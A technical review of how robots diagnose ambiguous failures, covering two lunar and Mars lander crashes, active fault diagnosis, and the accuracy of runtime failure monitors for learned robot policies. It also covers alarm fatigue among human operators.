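Reversing is the best response to a wet floor and possibly the worst to a trapped foot. Stopping is seldom the best response, but it is tolerable in every row, provided someone comes soon. This suggests a rule. If $\Theta$ is the set of causes still open and $A(\theta)$ the set of actions acceptable under cause $\theta$, choose an action $a$ that belongs to all of these sets:

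$$a \in \bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} A(\theta)$$

The rule doesn't account for how likely each cause is, so designers have to decide when a cause is improbable enough to leave out of $\Theta$. The robot will stop for every remote possibility if they leave out none, and it will eventually run someone over while reversing if they leave out causes too readily.

### When no action suits every cause

If the same robot is in a fire doorway while the fire alarm is sounding, no action is acceptable under both causes. If the floor is wet, the robot must back out so the door can close, but if it has trapped someone, it must not move.

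One way to handle an ambiguous failure is to find the cause. Another is to change the situation until one action suits every remaining possible cause. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) analyses the choice between the two when both draw on the same limited resource. Its example is a rescue robot 200 metres underground with 14% of its battery left and sensor readings that fit either a methane leak or smoke from a fire. Finding out which it is would use 6% of the battery. Forcing open the ventilation doors would also use 6%, but it would clear the air so that the robot could leave by the main shaft in either case. The robot does not have enough charge to do both and still reach the surface.

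The delivery robot could cut motor power and release its brakes. On a level floor, a nurse could then look underneath, free anyone trapped and roll the cabinet out of the doorway. This works only if a nurse is nearby and the designers have fitted brakes that release without motor power.

Guo and Wang show that any such problem has a minimum budget below which no method can guarantee a correct recovery. When their planner finds no plan within its permitted risk and no action that suits every cause, it takes the least risky action available. They tested the planner on simulated computer-network incidents and a simple grid world. Removing the actions that allow one response to work for several causes lowered its recovery score by 0.12 to 0.34. Replacing them with irrelevant actions that used as much of the budget produced the same drop, so the benefit did not come just from having more options.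 They have not yet shown that a physical robot can recognise the helpful actions for itself.

### Two landers

A landing spacecraft cannot stop and wait for help. Two landers crashed after their software found a conflict between a sensor's readings and its own calculations and handled it wrongly.

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander on 26 April 2023. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes how the lander's measured altitude rose sharply as it flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The reading, which came from a laser rangefinder according to SpaceNews, was correct. But a faulty sensor could have produced the same jump, and the software had a filter that rejected any altitude too far from its own estimate, so it stopped using the rangefinder. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s and calculated that it was on the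 surface when it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace had added the filter as a protection against hardware faults. It had also changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A map of that terrain would have given the software a second explanation for the jump. The filter could also have kept checking the readings it rejected. A broken rangefinder is unlikely to give altitudes that fall steadily at the lander's own rate of descent, although one with a constant error would do so.

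Always trusting the rangefinder would not have been safe either. The company's next lander, Resilience, made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser rangefinder began giving wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres, according to Han and colleagues.

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the inquiry, which ESA's inspector general chaired. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at that maximum rate, but it was swinging back and forth. As a result, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees and placed the lander almost upside down.

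The radar then switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert distance into altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt:

$$\text{altitude} = \text{distance} \times \cos(\text{tilt})$$

A consistency check between the Schiaparelli lander's radar and rotation sensor failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause this. They also thought the lander could not land without the radar, so they wrote the software to use it anyway after the time limit. The software combined a correct distance with a wrong orientation of 165 degrees. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true height of 3.7 km became roughly −3.6 km, which is below ground, and the software released the parachute. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander hit the ground at 540 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli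 landing investigation completed*.

Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct sensor reading and Schiaparelli's accepted one, but both kept a wrong estimate because their designers had considered only whether the sensor was wrong when the two disagreed. Rejecting a suspect reading can therefore cause the loss it is meant to prevent, and so can overriding a failed check.

Simple plausibility checks could have settled the ambiguity on Schiaparelli. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several, such as checking that altitude is not negative and has not dropped from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not pointing at the sky. The lander had time to use this evidence, because under the planned timeline it could have stayed on its parachute for roughly 40 seconds more, which was acceptable whichever instrument was wrong.

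The inquiry concluded that, even without better handling of the conflict, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the engineers had expected. It was more cautious about recovery after the error, saying only that a landing was potentially still achievable.

### Acting to find the cause

Passive monitoring can leave a failure ambiguous indefinitely. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, give an example in which a fault halves the effect of one of two controls. If the system never uses that control, it behaves the same with or without the fault, so more data does not help. In active diagnosis, the system chooses its actions partly to distinguish between possible causes.

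Kong and colleagues simulated a satellite around Mars that might have lost some turning force about one of its three axes. When the satellite used its usual commands, their method failed to identify its condition in more than 45% of trials, even with a long record of data. When the software chose commands to distinguish the possible faults, the failure rate fell rapidly. In the one trial they show in detail, the extra commands barely changed the satellite's movement. The benefit shrank when they halved the force available for the test commands.

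The order of routine commands alone can determine whether a failure is ambiguous. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) describes a system with a pump, a valve and a single sensor that detects whether liquid is flowing. The valve can stick open or closed. When there is demand, the controller must start the pump and open the valve. When demand ends, it must stop the pump and close the valve.

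| Command order | What happens if the valve sticks open |
|---|---|
| start pump, open valve, close valve, stop pump | flow continues after the command to close, which reveals the fault |
| open valve, start pump, stop pump, close valve | the pump is always off when the valve should be closed, so the fault never shows |

Both orders complete the task equally well, but an observer can diagnose the fault only with the first. The 1998 method finds such orders automatically. It starts with a controller that permits every acceptable sequence, builds the system's diagnoser, and removes the commands that would let the system cycle indefinitely among uncertain states. Removing commands can leave the system stuck before the observer can tell whether the fault has occurred, so the procedure checks for this and repeats until no more commands need to be removed.

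The result is less restrictive than a fixed sequence. For example, the controller may use the second order as long as it next starts the pump before opening the valve. If liquid flows when the pump starts, the valve is stuck open. Designers can allow more such deviations, but this slows detection. The guarantee depends on the model, which in this example does not include pump failures.

This kind of test takes almost no extra effort, because the machine has to issue the commands anyway. Stopping the delivery robot is a safe test of the same kind, and it separates two of the four causes from the rest. If the encoders still read 0.9 m/s after the motors lose power on a level floor, the pulses are false. If the lidar scans were changing and stop changing when the robot is stopped, the robot was moving and the position estimate had frozen.

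### Robots that test themselves

*Self-Debugging Robots* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2024) applies the idea to a Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm. The robot's software contains a graph that links eight checks, such as "the camera can see the gripper", through its components to ten possible problems. When a check fails, the robot lists the problems that could explain the failure and looks for another check that would narrow the list. Preferably, this check bears on about half of the remaining problems, so that either result rules out about half. If exactly one of the ten problems is present and every check splits the list evenly, four checks are enough. A planning program works out the movements for each check, so engineers do not have to script them.

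In the first demonstration, something covered the camera on the robot's head, and the robot registered obstacles wherever it turned. It held its gripper in front of the camera, but the camera did not detect the gripper, so either the camera or the arm could have been at fault. The robot then moved the gripper in front of its lidar, which detected it, so the arm was working. No available test could distinguish a broken camera from a covered one. The robot could fix only a covered camera, so it swept its arm past its head, cleared the obstruction and finished its trip. Trying a repair can serve as a test if the repair does no harm when the diagnosis is wrong.

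The robot's conclusion was less accurate when the researchers covered the lidar. Sweeping the arm in front of it did not help, so the robot classified the lidar as broken, ignored its data and drove on slowly with the camera. The response was workable despite the wrong diagnosis. In another demonstration, the robot dealt with a covered camera and a slow wheel one after the other. In the last demonstration, the researchers triggered the emergency stop. Every test required movement, so all of them failed, and the robot called for help without settling on a cause.

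These are four staged demonstrations on one robot, with no measured success rate. Engineers had to list the problems and remedies in advance. The method also assumes that faults are not intermittent, so it does not cover the delivery robot's loose encoder cable, where the encoder passes if the contacts happen to touch during the test.

In their 2026 study of the Sentry dives, Thierauf and Scheutz describe an ambiguity that shows the need for self-diagnosis, which they did not test. A sensor that always fails partway through a dive might be flooding at depth, or someone might have set it to switch off after a certain time. The dive records fit both causes, but a long dive in shallow water would show which one is responsible.

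Finding one cause of a failure does not show that it is the only one. In an example from *RoboDx* (2026), a test of how well AI agents diagnose and repair robot software, a program has two faults. The first makes the robot's response too weak and causes test failures by itself. The second removes a speed limit that applies while the robot turns, and causes test failures only together with the first. The AI model Opus probed the robot without access to its code and named the first fault as the only one, stating a confidence of 0.5. A technician who fixed that fault would see the tests pass even though the speed limit was still missing.

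### The risk of a test and the cost of waiting

A test is an action, so like any other action it should be acceptable under every cause that has not been ruled out. Thierauf and Scheutz's rule selects tests only by how well they split the list of possible causes. A hospital robot that swings its arm to check its camera could hit a patient the camera has failed to detect.

After the delivery robot stops, a wet floor and a trapped foot remain possible. Backing up ten centimetres might free the robot and save the 12 minutes that Siwek and Świetlicka assume for clearing a fault. It might also drag someone. Let $q$ be the probability that someone is trapped, $H$ the harm of dragging them and $W$ the cost of the delay. As a first approximation, reversing is justified only if

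$$qH < (1-q)W.$$

If the hospital considers an injury as bad as 10,000 such delays, $q$ must be below about 1 in 10,000. A low motor current cannot justify that much confidence, because the current is also low when a foot lifts the wheels. The formula leaves out the harm of keeping someone pinned while the robot waits. That harm is a reason to call staff as soon as the robot stops, instead of after a series of tests, but not a reason to reverse, since reversing could make the injury worse.

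Where a wrong guess is merely expensive, the balance can favour acting. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated an arm that drops objects because its grip is weak, the object is heavy or the surface is slippery. Each cause needs a different repair. They set the cost of a correct repair at 1, of a wrong one at 11 (including the retry) and of a question to a person at 3. The simulated person names the right cause 80% of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

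$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p, \qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p.$$

Asking and acting have the same expected penalty at $p \approx 0.59$. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If it is right 80% of the time, it should act, because the penalties are then 4.8 and 3.0. If the penalty for a question is 10 instead of 3, the robot should never ask.

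The cause of an ambiguous failure can often be identified from data the robot's sensors already collect. The best classifier in the study identified the cause of a dropped object 55% of the time from camera images, compared with about 35% for guessing, and 99% of the time from forces measured at the wrist and gripper. Reading a force sensor requires no movement and interrupts nobody, so the robot should do it before asking a question or running a physical test. These figures come from a simulator whose images omit visible clues, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load, so real cameras may do better.

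Pathak and Krishna also tested six AI models that interpret images and text on the choice between acting and asking. When the penalty for asking changed, none of the models adjusted how often it asked in the way the formula requires, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Designers who use such a model should therefore measure its accuracy on known failures and use that measurement to set the threshold.

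## Failure detection for robots run by learned policies

Suppose the hospital adds an arm to the delivery robot to lift a rack of specimen tubes from its drawer onto the laboratory desk. Desks, racks and lighting vary too much for hand-written rules, so the engineers use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a network is a learned policy, meaning it is trained to choose movements using examples, usually recordings of people steering a robot through the task.

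Unlike an encoder with its own electronics, a vision-language-action model does not signal a fault by sending an error code or falling silent. At each decision it calculates a chunk, which is a list of the next several movements. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the model then calculates a new one from fresh images. The model produces a chunk for any image, including one of an empty drawer or the inside of a lens cap. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, shows two of them missing an object with the gripper and then still making the movements to put it down.

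Robots run by learned policies often fail. According to *SAFE*, their success rates fall from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones. Diagnostic graphs for perception help little because they compare the outputs of separate detectors, while these robots use a single network for everything between the camera and the motors. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of trouble.

### Unfamiliar images

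An image unlike those from successful runs may be a warning. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measure unfamiliarity with two small networks. One of them, $g$, has random settings that never change. They train the other, $f$, to reproduce the output of $g$ on images from successful runs. The novelty score of an image $o$ is the gap between the two outputs:

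$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The gap between the two networks' outputs is small for images like those in the training set. It is usually larger for other images, because training did not make the networks agree on them.

An unfamiliar image does not necessarily mean a failure, since the laboratory may have bought a new desk that the arm can handle. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *EgoOddball* that novelty can be badly misleading. They took recordings of 20 trials in which a real robot pushed a chair, and scored each trial by how far its early images differed from those of successful runs. They judged the score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The novelty score reached 0.94. When they blacked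 out the middle quarter of every image, a simple form of fault injection, the novelty scores rose but the AUROC fell to 0.33.

### Movements that contradict each other

Successive chunks overlap. If the model plans 16 movements and the robot carries out eight before the next plan, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) treats a large disagreement between these overlapping movements as a sign of erratic behaviour. Agia's method, STAC, draws many plans at each decision and measures how much the whole collection has shifted, because comparing single plans would be misleading. If there are two good ways around a bottle, one plan can turn left and the next right by chance. STAC adds up the shifts over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

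STAC misses failures in which the model is consistently wrong, such as when an arm stalls or steadily carries the rack to the wrong desk. Agia's full system, Sentinel, also uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, to check from video and a task description whether the robot is making progress. Agia reports that STAC and the vision-language model together detected over 97% of failures across simulated and real tasks.

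The detectors look less impressive individually. Ten of the 20 chair trials failed. Li and colleagues report that the variants of STAC flagged seven to nine of the failures and one or two of the successes. GPT-4o flagged nine failures and no successes, while Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged nine failures and five successes. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. GPT-4o raised its alarms at step 38 on average, compared with steps 23 to 30 for STAC. This delay fits Agia's division of labour, since a stalled arm is less urgent than a flailing one.

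### Requiring both signs

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, raises an alarm only when the images are unfamiliar and the planned movements are uncertain at the same time. It measures uncertainty by entropy instead of by how far apart the plans lie. Suppose the model draws 64 plans and the software divides the space in front of the gripper into eight bins. The entropy is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

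where $p_i$ is the share of plans in bin $i$. If half the plans go left around a bottle and half go right, two bins hold 32 plans each and the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans scatter evenly over all eight bins, it is 3 bits. The left and right plans may lie far apart, but each is a clear choice, so the low figure is the sensible one. FIPER adds up the entropy over the movements in a chunk. It then sums both scores over a short window of recent decisions, so that a single odd image does not set off the alarm.

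The usual measure for monitors like this is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. In simulation, FIPER scored 0.66 at sorting blocks, 0.73 at stacking them and 0.71 at PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. On real robots, it scored 0.85 at folding a rope into a pretzel and 0.96 at pushing the chair, with only 20 test runs for each.

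Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER flagged 91% of failures, but also 35% of successful runs. Requiring both signs was still a good decision, because when Römer and colleagues let either sign trigger the alarm, the monitor flagged every failure and 95% of successful runs.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, but engineers often have few recorded failures to set it with. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set the threshold using only successful runs.

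Take $M$ successful runs and note the highest score in each, $S_1, \dots, S_M$. Let $S_{M+1}$ be the highest score in a future successful run. If that run happens under the same conditions as the others, the $M+1$ numbers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The future run is then equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking. Put the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of the recorded values, $S_{(k)}$. Ignoring ties, a false alarm occurs only if the future run ranks above place $k$, so

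$$P(S_{M+1} > S_{(k)}) = \frac{M+1-k}{M+1}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ whenever $k \ge (1-\delta)(M+1)$. The argument assumes nothing about what the scores measure or how they are distributed.

Suppose the hospital records ten successful handovers, with highest scores of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.4, and accepts false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. Then $k$ must be at least $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, so the threshold is the tenth value, 4.4. The chance of a false alarm in the next successful handover is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing a lower rate requires more runs, at least 19 for a 5% limit and at least 99 for 1%.

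The 9% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of ten runs the hospital might have recorded. There is an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) that all ten fall below the level that a fifth of successful runs exceed, in which case the real rate is above 20%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If the arm smoothly sets the rack on the wrong desk with a highest score of 3.2, no alarm sounds, and the derivation doesn't limit how often that happens. The guarantee also doesn't cover new conditions. If new ceiling lights added 1.5 to every score, six of the ten recorded runs would exceed the threshold, although all ten succeeded.

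Römer and colleagues prove the guarantee for FIPER. FIPER needs both signs to raise an alarm, so it can't raise more false alarms than either sign would alone. But scores vary during a run, and they got their best results by setting a separate threshold for each step. The proof doesn't apply to that version, because a run with many steps has many chances for a false alarm.

| FIPER's threshold | Failures flagged | False alarms in successful runs | Does the guarantee apply? |
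|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | no |
| Band fitted to whole runs | 72% | 16% | yes |
| One constant value | 59% | 13% | yes |

Römer and colleagues averaged these results over promised limits of 1% to 10%, which implies an average of at most 5.5%. Even the two versions with a guarantee gave more than twice that, probably because many test runs used altered objects and because the same successful runs served both to train the novelty network and to set the threshold. Each of these breaks the exchangeability assumption.

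### Scores from inside the model

SAFE uses the model's activations, the numbers its last layer produces before the model outputs a movement. In plots of these numbers, failing runs from different tasks move into the same region. SAFE trains a small network to convert the activations into a failure score, using runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures.

SAFE's main advantage is that it works to some extent on tasks that were not in its training data. Averaged over four simulated combinations of model and task set, its better version reached an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, against 0.74 for the best alternative. It adds less than a millisecond per decision. SAFE also ranked first in a real-robot test of 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. Repeating that test on a hospital's own arm would require 390 failures. The false alarm guarantee does not hold on new tasks,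 because the threshold is set using familiar ones.

A single score does not indicate what went wrong. MIND, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tries to supply this. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each list of activations $x$ from a large stock of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Training minimises

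$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. In OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, about 50 of 16,384 features are active at a time.

The software then tries to name each feature from a fixed list of statements, such as "the gripper closes next". It keeps a name only if the statement is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, in runs not used to choose the name. The monitor tracks how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. It combines these in a weighted sum and raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for three frames. Because each feature adds to the sum separately, the software can list the features that contributed most. If "the gripper closes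 next" is active but "the gripper is near the bowl" never was, the arm probably closed its gripper too early.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the features' names by forcing features on during simulated runs. With OpenVLA, the arm's movement matched the feature's name for 12 of 14 movements. With π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, forcing a feature on moved the arm in the direction opposite to the feature's name. A feature's name can therefore be a reliable sign of the arm's next movement without describing the feature's effect.

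In simulation with π0.5, MIND reached an AUROC of 0.991 on 77 failed and 88 successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations, without names, reached 0.988, so using names did not reduce accuracy. MIND flagged 99% of the failures, typically ten steps after the trouble began, and raised false alarms in 3% of the successful runs.

Ahmed and colleagues tested several variants of their failure detector, all specified in advance, on a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best variant flagged 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successes and an AUROC of 0.84. Their main variant had an AUROC of 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.95, so it may have been no better than guessing. On a second task, stacking cups, the best variant flagged 8 of 14 failures.

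They attribute the drop to short recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the monitor practical, because nobody in a hospital would let a failing arm keep moving for a minute to give the software more evidence. The monitor's explanations of failures also call for caution, as they gave the right type for only 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked.

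### Predicting the next movement's result

The monitors described so far judge only the present situation. ReAP (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the outcome of the proposed movement. One network learns to rate the risk in a camera image. Another uses the proposed chunk and a compressed version of the current image to predict the compressed image after the movement. The first network then rates the risk in that prediction before the arm moves.

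To test whether the forecast depended on the proposed movement, Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed action chunks with chunks from other runs of the same task. This lowered the forecaster's time-weighted accuracy from 0.683 to 0.618. Time-weighted accuracy is like balanced accuracy, except that a flagged failure earns less credit the later the alarm comes.

ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy in each of four simulated settings, scoring between 0.65 and 0.78. FIPER matched or beat it on plain balanced accuracy in three of them, but raised alarms later. For the real-robot comparison, Liu and colleagues ran every monitor on the same recordings. The table gives balanced accuracy.

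| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SAFE | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Performance differs more between tasks than between most of the monitors. FIPER is close to guessing with cloth but as good as ReAP with cubes, so a hospital could not rely on a figure published for a different task. ReAP is fast enough for live use. Its forecast adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needs, for a total of 81. STAC and FIPER bring the total to about 224 milliseconds because they draw several plans.

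ReAP raises an alarm if either the current image or the forecast looks too risky. If each check has a false alarm limit of $\delta$, the limit for the two together rises to $2\delta$. Nobody marked when each failure began, so the training label climbs from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. The label therefore partly measures elapsed time, which can also distort tests of such monitors.

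### A clock as a competitor

In most of these tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot usually continues until it reaches a step limit. Failed runs therefore last longer, which gives a monitor that can raise an alarm at any step more chances to do so. In the 20 chair trials, successes took 12 to 24 steps and failures took 40 to 84. A rule that raised an alarm at step 30 would have classified all 20 trials correctly without using a camera.

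Li and colleagues calculated how much credit a monitor can earn this way. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ the same share for failed runs. A monitor that only counts steps must raise its alarm at the same step $\tau$ in every run that is still going. It flags a share $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of the failures and leaves a share $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes alone. Its balanced accuracy is

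$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - F_F(\tau) + F_S(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D^+), \qquad D^+ = \max_\tau \big[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\big].$$

The best choice of $\tau$ reaches this ceiling. If all runs last equally long, $D^+$ is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5. If every failure outlasts every success, $D^+$ and the ceiling are both 1. Calculating the ceiling requires only the lengths and outcomes of the runs, so anyone can do it before building a monitor. Li and colleagues calculated it for 25 published sets of runs and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In most of the other four, the robot kept running after it had succeeded.

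A ceiling is calculated with hindsight, so they also built a clock that a developer could have used. The clock's score is the number of steps so far, and its threshold is set from successful runs by the same procedure as FIPER's.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: clock | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy: clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (simulated) | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
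| Stacking (simulated) | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT (simulated) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel (real) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Chair (real) | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matches or beats FIPER's balanced accuracy on every task except stacking, where the clock's threshold was so late that it never raised an alarm. Its largest lead was on PushT, where it scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. Every failed PushT run lasted the full 38 steps. Both monitors flagged nearly all of these failures, but FIPER also raised an alarm in 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock.

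FIPER does much better against the clock on time-weighted accuracy, which penalises the clock for having to wait until most successful runs would have finished. On this measure, the clock never scored significantly above FIPER and was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. However, a step-counting rule tuned with hindsight could still have beaten FIPER on stacking (0.646) and PushT (0.570).

The clock's high score doesn't prove that FIPER works by timing. On PushT, FIPER flagged 78% of the failures before the step by which 95% of the successful calibration runs had ended. A fairer test is to take only the runs still going at a given step and check which of them the monitor has flagged by then. The clock scores exactly 0.5 on this test, which is chance, because it treats all those runs alike. A quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking, both better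 than chance. On PushT it was not reliably better than chance at any point tested. FIPER therefore gives some early warning, but much less than its headline figures suggest.

Sentinel's published runs gave a similar result. The clock scored between 0.89 and 1.00, and neither STAC nor any of the vision-language models was reliably better. STAC adds up its scores over the whole run, so its total grows with time. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that such totals distinguish failed runs mainly by their length.

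SAFE's evaluation is less affected by run length because it cuts every run to the length of the shortest one in the same task. In one of its simulated data sets, all the failures and none of the successes ran to the time limit, so elapsed time alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on complete runs. After the cut, this fell to 0.59, which is still above chance because tasks differ in both length and failure rate. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's learned detectors, so this result supports its test method more than its scores.

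They then tested the explanation directly on 816 new simulated runs of GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, with the analysis fixed in advance. When every run continued to the step limit, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they ended the same runs at the moment of success, with the robot, images and monitor unchanged, it rose to 0.965. They acknowledge that this result is almost inevitable, since it requires only that successes end before the limit.

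Among GR00T runs still going at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, a score based on unfamiliar camera images had an AUROC of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68, so it carried some information beyond timing. In a separate test on 1,248 new runs, adding this score to the robot's joint positions and past commands raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 that Li and colleagues had set as worthwhile. The commands came from a model that uses the camera, so they already contain some visual information. The test therefore shows that this particular image score adds little, but it doesn't rule out other uses of vision.

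Most of the audit is exploratory, and both real tasks in the table have only 20 runs. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, and it also applies to newer monitors. MIND's 0.991 comes from simulated runs in which failures lasted longer. The best argument for MIND is its speed, since it raised its alarm ten steps after the trouble began, while a rule based on run length took 158. ReAP's main measure already penalises late alarms.

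### What the monitors can be trusted to do

A learned monitor can reasonably pause an arm and call for help if the hospital has recorded its own runs of the task under the same conditions, as long as a pause is safe and causes little disruption. It should not be the only protection against injury. MIND detected 8 of 11 failures on the stove, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 94%, or from "none" to "medium" on the scale for diagnostic coverage. Limits on the arm's speed and force should therefore work independently of the model and its monitor.

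Even if an alarm only pauses the robot, unnecessary pauses may be too frequent to tolerate. If 5% of handovers fail and the monitor performs as MIND did on the stove, then in 1,000 handovers it would flag about 36 of the 50 failures and interrupt about 119 handovers that were going well.

Acting on the alarms has also not been proven to help. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them affect the robot, and Li and colleagues consider the benefits of intervention unproven. In their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise call intervention triggered by uncertainty immature.

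The hospital should start with a timer. If it records 19 successful handovers and sets the timer to the length of the longest, the timer will interrupt at most 5% of successful handovers under the same conditions and will catch every arm that stalls. It won't help when the arm drops a rack in the third second, or puts it on the wrong desk and finishes on time. A camera-based monitor is worth adding only if it catches these failures, so the hospital should test it on them and report the timer's score alongside.

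## What human operators notice and miss

Pausing an arm and calling for help is useful only if somebody answers and works out what to do. Before a person can deal with a failure, evidence of it must exist in the robot's data, appear on a display, catch the person's attention and make sense to them while there is still time to act. The table shows how each step could go wrong when the delivery robot with the loose encoder cable rolls past the laboratory.

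| Step | How the failure gets lost | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Available | No sensor records the missed door | A tag on the door frame that the robot can read |
| Displayed | The camera records the door, but the operator's screen shows only a map | Show the camera image |
| Noticed | The door goes by on the screen while the operator is helping another robot | An alarm |
| Understood | The alarm reads "position residual high", and the operator assumes a wet floor | Name the possible causes |
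| Acted on in time | The operator presses stop after the robot has rolled into a busy ward | An automatic stop |

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the operator deals with only $0.95^5$, or 77%, of failures. A better sensor improves just the first step.

### Alarms that are nearly always false

False alarms can already outnumber real ones at the 2% fault rate that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, and the imbalance grows as faults become rarer. Suppose one mission in 10,000 has a fault, and a monitor detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy missions. A million missions then produce 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

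$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%,$$

or about one in a hundred. Better detection would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every fault would raise the figure only to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 healthy missions would raise it to about half.

People adjust their behaviour to such odds. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, alarms interrupted students during a demanding task, and the students knew that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. An operator who responded to the robot monitor's alarms in this way would ignore 98 of the 99 real ones. That extrapolates well below the lowest rate in the experiment, but it shows how an operator could ignore nearly all the failures a monitor detects, even when the monitor detects 99% of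 them.

Hospital staff already face this problem with patient monitors. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that 99% of alarms on an ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more of those that needed no action had sounded in the previous two hours. Busy periods may explain part of that delay, but a delivery robot beeping for help in the same corridor would still need the attention of the same nurses.

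Process plants limit how many alarms reach each operator. ISA-18.2, an American standard on alarm systems, and EEMUA 191, a British guide, both list a long-run average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage at two alarms every ten minutes and classifies more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

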